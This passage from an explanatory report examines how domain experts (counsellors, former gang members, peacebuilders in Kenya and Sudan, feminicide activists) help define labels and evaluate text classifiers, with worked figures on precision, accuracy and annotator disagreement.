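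Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, but the summary seems to have made the researcher search too literally and reject a good description, rather than accept a bad one. Showing a model's output first can therefore also make the model look worse than it is. The evidence is thin because there were only three reversals, all by one person, and the procedure required a second look at rejected features anyway. Still, it is easy to have experts read the text first.

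### Developers and therapists as experts

The choice of experts affects what a session can reveal. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024), by Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, describes a tool for inspecting classifiers that have many similar labels. The team designed it between November 2022 and October 2023, before the current generation of models. The six experts who advised them specialized in language technology. In semi-structured interviews, which combine planned questions with follow-ups, the first three asked for a way to compare models, clearer headings and better sorting of the list of labels the model confused.

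These requests from classifier developers are sensible and help them see that a model confuses two labels, but they may not know whether the confusion matters. A clinician or caseworker could say whether the two labels would lead to different decisions about a patient or family.

CORE-MI, a system for rating counselling sessions, labels therapists' own words. It looks for the techniques of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change. It labels open questions and reflections as good practice, and unsolicited advice and confrontation as bad practice, and it also rates the counsellor's empathy. According to Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018), its developers trained it on 300,000 statements from 356 sessions that psychology experts had coded, and its accuracy is about 90% compared with a human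 expert.

For *It's hard to argue with a computer* (2018), Hirsch, Soma and Merced had 10 novice and 11 experienced counsellors each record a mock session. The counsellors then received CORE-MI's ratings and discussed them in interviews. Novices seemed willing to accept the ratings because they considered them objective. Experienced counsellors were more likely to question ratings that did not match their own impression of the session. In the radiology trial described earlier, less experienced doctors were likewise more easily misled by wrong estimates.

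In that trial, though, the researchers knew which estimates were wrong. If an experienced counsellor disputes a low empathy rating, they may have found an error or may be defending their own work. An independent expert could rate the same recording to help determine which. It would also help if counsellors rated their own sessions before seeing the system's ratings, so that they could not adjust theirs to match.

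All 21 counsellors thought the system could be used for feedback and supervision, although some had trouble understanding the measures and four worried that workplaces might misuse it. *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* describes an evaluation of CORE-MI, also with 21 providers, in which more than 80% found it easy to use and intended to adopt it. Usability answers like these are weak evidence that the labels are correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, a recent review, also warns against treating learners' opinions as a substitute for validating the scoring or measuring the effect on clients.

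Newer research also examines whether therapists welcome automated feedback. In *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs*, counsellors hoped it would help them improve, and one liked the idea of "having a score to compare myself to". A counsellor also reported joining the project because supervisor feedback three times a year was too infrequent. People who volunteer for that reason may be keener on such systems than their colleagues. Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, set out to assess whether a ten-week programme was practical, acceptable to therapists and of some initial clinical use.

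To find out whether the labels are right, a researcher would have to discuss individual statements. They could play a counsellor a short passage from a colleague's session, ask for a label, and only then show the system's label. With a colleague's session, the counsellor would not be tempted to defend their own work.

### From reasons to error rates

A handful of participants can easily miss a common objection. Suppose that one practitioner in five would object to a label definition because it ignores a family's history. The chance that none of five randomly chosen participants would raise the objection is

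0.8⁵ = 0.33

or about one in three. With ten participants, it is still 11%. In practice, researchers often recruit from a single agency, whose staff may share the same training and the same blind spots.

Larger studies are expensive, mainly because coding takes so long. Wurgaft and colleagues' human coders needed an average of eight hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings, or about ten minutes each. At that pace, a coder would need about 16 hours for recordings of eight experts labelling 12 texts each. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded nearly 5,000 of the arithmetic recordings in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other. Arithmetic steps are probably easier to code than a remark such as "I'd still flag it", so researchers should check a model's coding of expert speech against their own.

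Even when researchers code an expert's stated reason correctly, it may not be the real reason for the label. Ericsson and Simon noted in 1980 that repeated mental steps can become automatic, leaving people little to report. They were more optimistic in a later paper, since experts in many fields do voice plans and evaluations as they work. But a caseworker who has read thousands of notes may still recognize a problem at once and work out the reason only when asked.

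Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the text. In the invented example, they could delete "Says she's 'back at meetings'" and give the two versions of the note to different caseworkers. If far fewer caseworkers flag the shorter version, the mother's history probably influences the label. If the two versions get the same labels, the stated reason was probably wrong, or at least doesn't apply to most caseworkers.

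Researchers also can't use sessions to estimate how often a model makes a particular kind of error, especially when they choose difficult texts to give experts something to discuss. If missing context explains six of 12 disagreements in a session, it may explain far more or far less than half of the model's errors across the collection. The interviews with Scottish officials about their use of "Other" in Consult had the same limitation.

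Evaluators can turn the reasons experts give in the sessions into error codes, then have experts apply the codes to a random sample of mismatches to estimate how often each reason occurs. It makes sense to hold the sessions before writing the codes, because a developer who has never worked on a child welfare case may not think to include a code for a note whose meaning becomes clear only months later.

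## Group deliberation over what a label should mean

A think-aloud session may show that two caseworkers label a note differently because they understand the label differently. In group deliberation, experts decide together which understanding the written definition should follow. They help write the definitions, label texts separately, discuss the texts they disagree on and revise the definitions. They or the researchers judge a model only after these steps.

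Annotators often meet, but many of these meetings don't change the label definitions. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 12 for which annotators met only to resolve disagreements and 10 for which they met to refine the guidelines. Better guidelines affect every post that people label afterwards, not only the one in dispute.

### How a definition changes

Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, used this design to label online abuse of women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. They worked with civil-society organizations in Jordan, French-speaking West Africa and Kenya. Each language had two annotators and a more experienced third who settled their disagreements. After each of the first two batches, the researchers met the annotators to discuss the posts they had disagreed on.

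Some posts insulted a man with a slur normally aimed at women, and the definition of "gendered content" did not cover them. The group decided that such posts are gendered but usually not gender-based violence, because no woman is the target. They made an exception for extreme slurs that would probably distress women who read them. The annotators then relabelled the earlier posts under the new rule.

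Relabelling keeps the dataset consistent, but it makes scores from before and after the change incomparable. Suppose a model flags 70 posts as violence because they contain such slurs, 50 of them aimed at women and 20 at men. If the old labels count all 70 as violence, the model's precision is 100%. Under the new rule, only the 50 aimed at women count, so precision falls to 50/70, or 71%, although the model's output is the same. Evaluators should score every model against labels made under the final definition.

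It is unclear whether the meetings made the annotators more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.40 to 0.66 across languages and types of label, but Zhang and colleagues don't give separate figures for before and after the meetings.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) reports a more direct test, though with crowdworkers instead of experts. Small groups discussed how toxic 50 online comments were and proposed rules to prevent similar disagreements. Other workers then rated the same comments with the five resulting rules added to their instructions. The researchers repeated this with similarity ratings of 50 word pairs, using six new rules.

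The rules significantly reduced disagreement on the most disputed tenth of the items. Across all items, average disagreement rose slightly, but not significantly. The most disputed tenth is only five comments and five word pairs, and items chosen for extreme disagreement tend to show less of it when people rate them again. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because disagreement on those items did not fall significantly when other workers saw extra context instead of the new rules.

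Some of the rules were too vague to help with other items. One rule was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which leaves each reader to decide what is condescending. The workers who applied the rules also hadn't been part of the conversations that produced them, like the outside coders who had only the published codebook for European Council summits. Organizers should therefore spend discussion time on the most disputed texts and test each new rule on people who did not help write it.

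### Four readers of the same tweets

Researchers had good reason to involve local people in defining labels well before today's language models. In the 2010s, social workers and computer scientists at Columbia University wanted to detect tweets that might lead to gang violence in Chicago, so that outreach workers could step in. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, describe how the team hired two young men who had left gangs. The men interpreted 185 tweets, and the researchers used their interpretations to train social work students, who labelled many more. The men also settled some of the students' disagreements.

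The two men recognized one tweet, in which the writer seemed to deny having killed somebody, as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. In another, the writer called marijuana by the name of a rival the writer had allegedly killed. The men explained that this insulted the dead man's gang, though an outsider might see only a reference to drugs. Local knowledge made the first tweet look less aggressive and the second more so.

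At first, the men left out much of what the researchers needed because they did not regard their knowledge as expertise. The researchers had them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gangs, which helped the men notice what needed explaining. Mixed groups may have the same advantage in a deliberation, since a newcomer asks about things everyone else takes for granted.

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) later compared the labels of two other local experts, a community member and an outreach worker, with those of two social work students. Both groups labelled the same 1,851 tweets with images. The table gives the share of tweets to which each person applied a label, and the correlation between the two groups, where 1 is perfect agreement.

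| Label | Local experts | Students | Correlation between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 13.4% and 20.3% | 2.9% and 4.8% | 0.38 |
| Loss (grief, death or imprisonment) | 18.6% and 11.8% | 15.9% and 15.3% | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 12.6% and 12.3% | 11.7% and 17.2% | 0.78 |

In 95% of the disagreements about aggression between the two groups, the experts had chosen the label and the students had not. Interviews with the experts revealed some of the reasons. For example, "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows membership, while "throwing down" the same sign shows disrespect. The experts and students often disagreed about tweets with hand gestures, but the two students did not disagree with each other, so hiring more students would probably not have revealed the problem.

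Differences in knowledge explain only part of the gap. The students had extensive training in how to label, whereas the researchers gave the experts no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn the experts' own. Patton and colleagues also suggest that the experts may flag more tweets because a missed threat could cost the life of someone they know, and that the students may flag fewer because they worry about stereotyping young Black people. Someone can quickly explain a hand sign to the students, but settling how cautious to be requires a decision about what the label is for.

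The experts admitted to sometimes selecting the wrong label by accident, and their correlation with each other on aggression was only 0.54.

A majority vote discards much of this information. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) covers the same tweets. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 of them, but a majority saw it in only 185. The number for loss fell much less, from 397 to 308. If both local experts saw a threat and both students did not, the vote was tied and the tweet presumably did not get the label, even though the experts may have been the only ones who understood it.

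### Peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan

Practitioners had a larger role in *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026). The peacebuilding organization Build Up and its partner DataValuePeople worked with six people in Kenya and five in Sudan who wanted to monitor divisive posts on social media. The Kenyan group came from government bodies, civil society and the media. The Sudanese group included a human-rights investigator, election observers and youth activists.

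Each group chose what to detect. The Kenyans chose polarization, which they broke down into stereotyping, dehumanizing or vilifying a group, treating its members as interchangeable, and calling for violence. The Sudanese chose hate speech. The groups helped write the guidelines, and then worked through four cycles:

1. At least three annotators independently labelled each post 0 (not polarizing or hateful), 1 (potentially) or 2 (definitely). They could also flag features such as vilification, and mark a post for review if the definition was unclear.
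2. The other annotators checked the posts that the first ones had identified as polarizing or hateful.
3. The researchers calculated how much the annotators disagreed on each post.
4. The group discussed the marked posts and those with high disagreement, and updated the labels. Some posts went back into later rounds for relabelling.

If the votes were tied, the post received the lower label, so two votes for "not" and two for "potentially" made it "not". Cheboi and colleagues chose this rule so that their counts would be a lower bound on the amount of hate speech or polarization. The second step also favours low counts, because it rechecks only posts already identified as hateful and so can't find hateful posts that were missed.

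That is sensible for a published estimate of how much hate a country's social media contains, but less suitable for testing a model. If a model flags a post that split the annotators evenly, the test counts the flag as a false alarm, even though half of them flagged the post too.

Local readers caught things that a general-purpose classifier would probably miss. In Sudan, an Arabic term meaning "the wonderful ones" had come to be used for ethnic hate speech. It would look harmless even to a native speaker who had not followed the change online. Discussion is particularly useful in such a case because an annotator who knows the new meaning can explain it to two who don't, instead of being outvoted by them.

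### Did participation improve the model?

Cheboi and colleagues trained a small language model for each country on the practitioners' labels and compared these models with existing ones. They conclude that the peacebuilders' participation contributed meaningfully to quality. For scoring, they counted both "potentially" and "definitely" as positive. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and those for Sudan are approximate.

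| Test set | Model | Positive posts found | Posts flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 355 hate posts | Trained on practitioners' labels | 138 | 325 | 0.673 |
| | Best generic Arabic model | 93 | 320 | 0.606 |
| | Keyword search the practitioners had used before | 35 | 270 | 0.527 |
| Kenya, 64 polarizing posts | Trained on practitioners' labels | 10 | 27 | 0.606 |
| | Best existing polarization model | 21 | 86 | 0.635 |
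| | Another existing model | 37 | 572 | 0.528 |

The Sudanese model found about 45 more hate posts than the best generic model while flagging about the same number of posts overall. It also found about four times as many hate posts as the keyword search, a difference that matters more to the people who had been relying on that search.

Even so, its recall was only 0.388, so it missed about six in ten of the hate posts. Its accuracy of 92.0% hides this. The test set had 355 hate posts in 4,645, so a model that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of

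(4,645 − 355) / 4,645 = 92.4%

which is higher. (The published accuracy figures fit better if the 4,645 posts do not include the 355, in which case the useless model would score 92.9%.)

The same effect appeared during training. After the first pass through the data, the model's scores matched those of a model that flags nothing, and its accuracy on the posts used to monitor training was 92.47%. After the fifth and final pass, it had learned to find some hate speech, but its accuracy had fallen to 92.02%.

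A model with precision below 50% is always less accurate than one that flags nothing, because its false alarms add more errors than its correct flags remove. It can still be useful. A peacebuilder who read the 325 flagged posts would find about 138 containing hate speech, compared with about 25 in 325 posts chosen at random.

In Kenya, the model trained on practitioners' labels did worse than an existing one, finding 10 of the 64 polarizing posts compared with 21. With so few posts, the difference in macro F1 could easily be due to chance, but the result does not support the claim that participation improved the model. Cheboi and colleagues point out that polarizing posts were rare, and the model had only 70 to learn from. If that is why it did worse, a better way of choosing posts might have helped more than further discussion. Zhang and colleagues collected posts through tip lines and keyword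 searches, then selected ones that would be informative for a model. About 42% of the posts in their experiments were positive, compared with about 1% in Kenya.

The better result in Sudan does not show that participation caused it either. The practitioners' labels formed the test set, while the generic models had learned from labels that other people made for other purposes. A model trained on one group's labels would be expected to match that group best, whether or not its members had deliberated. Cheboi and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the practitioners.

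To separate these effects, researchers could train the same model on the same posts with three sets of labels:

| Training labels | What they add |
|---|---|
| From outsiders who follow a written definition | Starting point |
| From practitioners, before discussion | Local knowledge |
| From practitioners, after discussion | Deliberation |

Practitioners from the same country who had not joined the discussions would label the test posts. The researchers could also give the final definitions to a current large language model, which might match the practitioners' labels reasonably well without being trained on them. At least some of the test posts should come from later months, because a random test set from the same period as the training posts can't show how accurately a model classifies posts once people replace "the wonderful ones" with a new term.

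Zhang and colleagues' results have the same limitation, since they tested their models partly on their own annotators' labels. They also show that a model may not learn a distinction that the annotators discussed at length. On those labels, the models with further training had higher F1 scores than existing ones, mainly because they found more abuse. But the version trained on all three languages also flagged many posts that mentioned women or gender harmlessly:

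| Language | Harmless gendered posts | Flagged by an existing OpenAI safety model | Flagged after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 136 | 12% | 59% |
| French | 278 | 54% | 79% |
| Swahili | 89 | 19% | 75% |

One of these false alarms was a post in which a woman complained that a man had taken her for "une go facile", African French slang for a promiscuous girl. She was reclaiming the phrase, not using it as an insult. The annotators had a separate label for gendered content so that models could learn not to flag such posts. Models trained for a single language made fewer of these mistakes but still flagged 66% of the harmless gendered posts in Swahili. Clearer definitions are therefore only a first step, and evaluators should test separately whether a model makes each distinction the experts agreed on.

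The last step of the design, in which experts judge the finished model, is the least documented. Cheboi and colleagues made both models available to the peacebuilders for testing but do not report how the peacebuilders judged individual errors.

### Workshops on reporting of feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender, and activists have long criticized how newspapers cover it. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) invited activists, journalists and researchers to label good and bad practices in news reports, and 79 people from 35 countries took part. Good practices included active wording that makes the killer's responsibility clear, such as "he killed his wife". Bad ones included blaming the victim and sensational language.

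The organizers drafted a list of labels from existing reporting guidelines and presented it as a starting point. At the first online workshop, in December 2024, 50 participants divided into English, Spanish and Portuguese rooms of five to ten people. Each person read and labelled up to three articles before the room discussed them. In one room, participants found six practices that the organizers had missed when they labelled the demonstration article.

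The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but the Spanish translation was "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have historically used to excuse the killings it describes. English and Spanish speakers therefore had different offences in mind for what was meant to be the same label. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should include the exact location of a crime, because countries have different norms for documenting crimes.

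The organizers dropped the idea of a single list for everyone and held separate workshops in Spanish and English, with participants grouped by region in rooms of three to five. In the Spanish workshop, most participants came from Latin America and could use shared knowledge to refine labels. One group discussed how the phrase "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean that a shooting might not carry elsewhere. The group then expanded the label for reports that present people as outsiders to also cover details of a crime that hint at social class.

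Agreement was harder in the English workshop, whose participants came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. They pointed out that local reports use categories such as "honor killings" and "dowry death", and a participant from Egypt warned that English-language coverage there is usually more progressive than Arabic coverage. So a model tested only on English articles could give a misleading picture of Egyptian news.

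As a result of the discussions, the organizers extended the task to include images and added a label for passive wording that excuses the perpetrator. Participants in both later workshops also proposed a label for reports that focus on the killer and neglect the victim. When activists found a sentence suspicious, journalists sometimes explained that it was standard newsroom practice.

Gao and colleagues call the aim of these discussions "tactical consensus", meaning a working agreement good enough to build a tool for a particular setting. The term is useful because it does not imply that the label has one correct meaning everywhere. The study provides evidence about how people can revise labels, but not about whether revised labels produce a better model, because it did not score a classifier. Some participants doubted that a classifier was needed, and one hoped that the process would teach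 people enough about media coverage to make an AI system unnecessary.

### Effects on the participants

Cheboi and colleagues interviewed all six Kenyan participants and four of the five Sudanese participants before and after the project. In the first interviews, the Kenyans all gave the highest possible rating for how likely they were to use AI in future, so their ratings could not rise. The Sudanese were more cautious, and some worried about whose interests AI would serve.

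Most participants still wanted to use text classifiers afterwards, but one Sudanese participant lowered her rating from five to three because the training data for Arabic conflict content was poor. Participants' concerns had also become more specific. They asked how often a model would need retraining as slang changed, and whether a government could use it for surveillance.

Participants described the group discussions as one of the most valuable parts of the project. To resolve a disagreement, they had to explain how they had reached a label, which showed them how their jobs and experiences affected their reading. But they learned less than expected about the technology, because they rarely worked with the data scientists who trained the models. These findings come from ten people who chose to take part and helped shape the research, with no comparison group, so other practitioners might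 react differently.

The work was also distressing. The Sudanese participants were reading hateful posts during a war in their own country, sometimes just after an atrocity. Several people said the cumulative effect was heavier than they had expected, and some said it changed how they used social media. They also thought that trauma and personal beliefs inevitably influenced their labels. Distress is therefore a problem for the evaluation as well as the participants, since a label made the day after a massacre might differ from one made a month later.

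Zhang and colleagues trained their annotators to recognize and reduce trauma before showing them any posts. Gao and colleagues encouraged breaks, set up group chats and weekly calls, and ended the first workshop by honouring victims and doing a breathing exercise. These are reasonable precautions, but neither study measured whether they reduced distress. About 45 people took part in Gao and colleagues' later workshops, and 28 of them went on to label articles on their own. Some of the rest may have found the material too upsetting, and others may just have been busy.

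Deliberation also takes much longer than ordinary labelling. Gao and colleagues estimate that a task an outside platform could finish in a week might take months. If five experts spend five minutes discussing each of 100 posts, they use almost 42 hours of working time between them. Labelling the same posts separately, at 20 seconds per post, would take them less than three hours in total. Gao and colleagues paid participants $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and paid extra for later labelling, but international payments were slow and researchers sometimes had to advance the money themselves.

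### Whose definition wins

A group can reach agreement because one member persuades the others with good reasons, or because that member is senior, confident or fluent in the language of the meeting. The reason for the agreement can't be determined from the final label. In Cheboi and colleagues' study in Kenya, government staff and civil-society workers discussed posts together. They might well differ over when criticism of a group becomes polarization, but the researchers do not report whose labels changed.

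Organizers could check whether a group's final labels mostly follow one person's view by keeping everyone's first labels. Suppose five people discuss 40 disputed posts, and the final labels match one person's first labels on 36 of them but nobody else's on more than 20. That person may know the subject best or may simply dominate the discussion. An outside expert could re-read some of the posts to help determine which.

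Another safeguard is to give each participant more power over the definitions. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), the researchers flagged a label for removal or major changes if even one participant gave negative feedback on it. This protects a lone dissenter, but it could also make a project discard a label that everyone else finds useful.

Some disagreements remain after a fair discussion. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that a majority vote often hides the opinion of the group that a statement targets. Pressure to agree in a meeting could hide that opinion too if only one or two members of the group are present. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction, so agreement may be harder to reach in groups with deeper political differences.

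One solution is to let annotators record that they could not agree. The annotators in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) first labelled samples independently, then reviewed the majority's choices one by one and discussed those that any of them disputed. They usually reached agreement, but when they could not, they recorded "No consensus". They used a separate label, "Cannot say", when they agreed that nobody could judge the sample, for example because its meaning depended on who was speaking. Supplying the missing context might resolve a "Cannot say" case but not necessarily a "No consensus" one. Under the peacebuilders' tie rule, an evenly split post would instead count as harmless, and someone who saw only the final labels could not tell that half of the annotators had considered it hateful.
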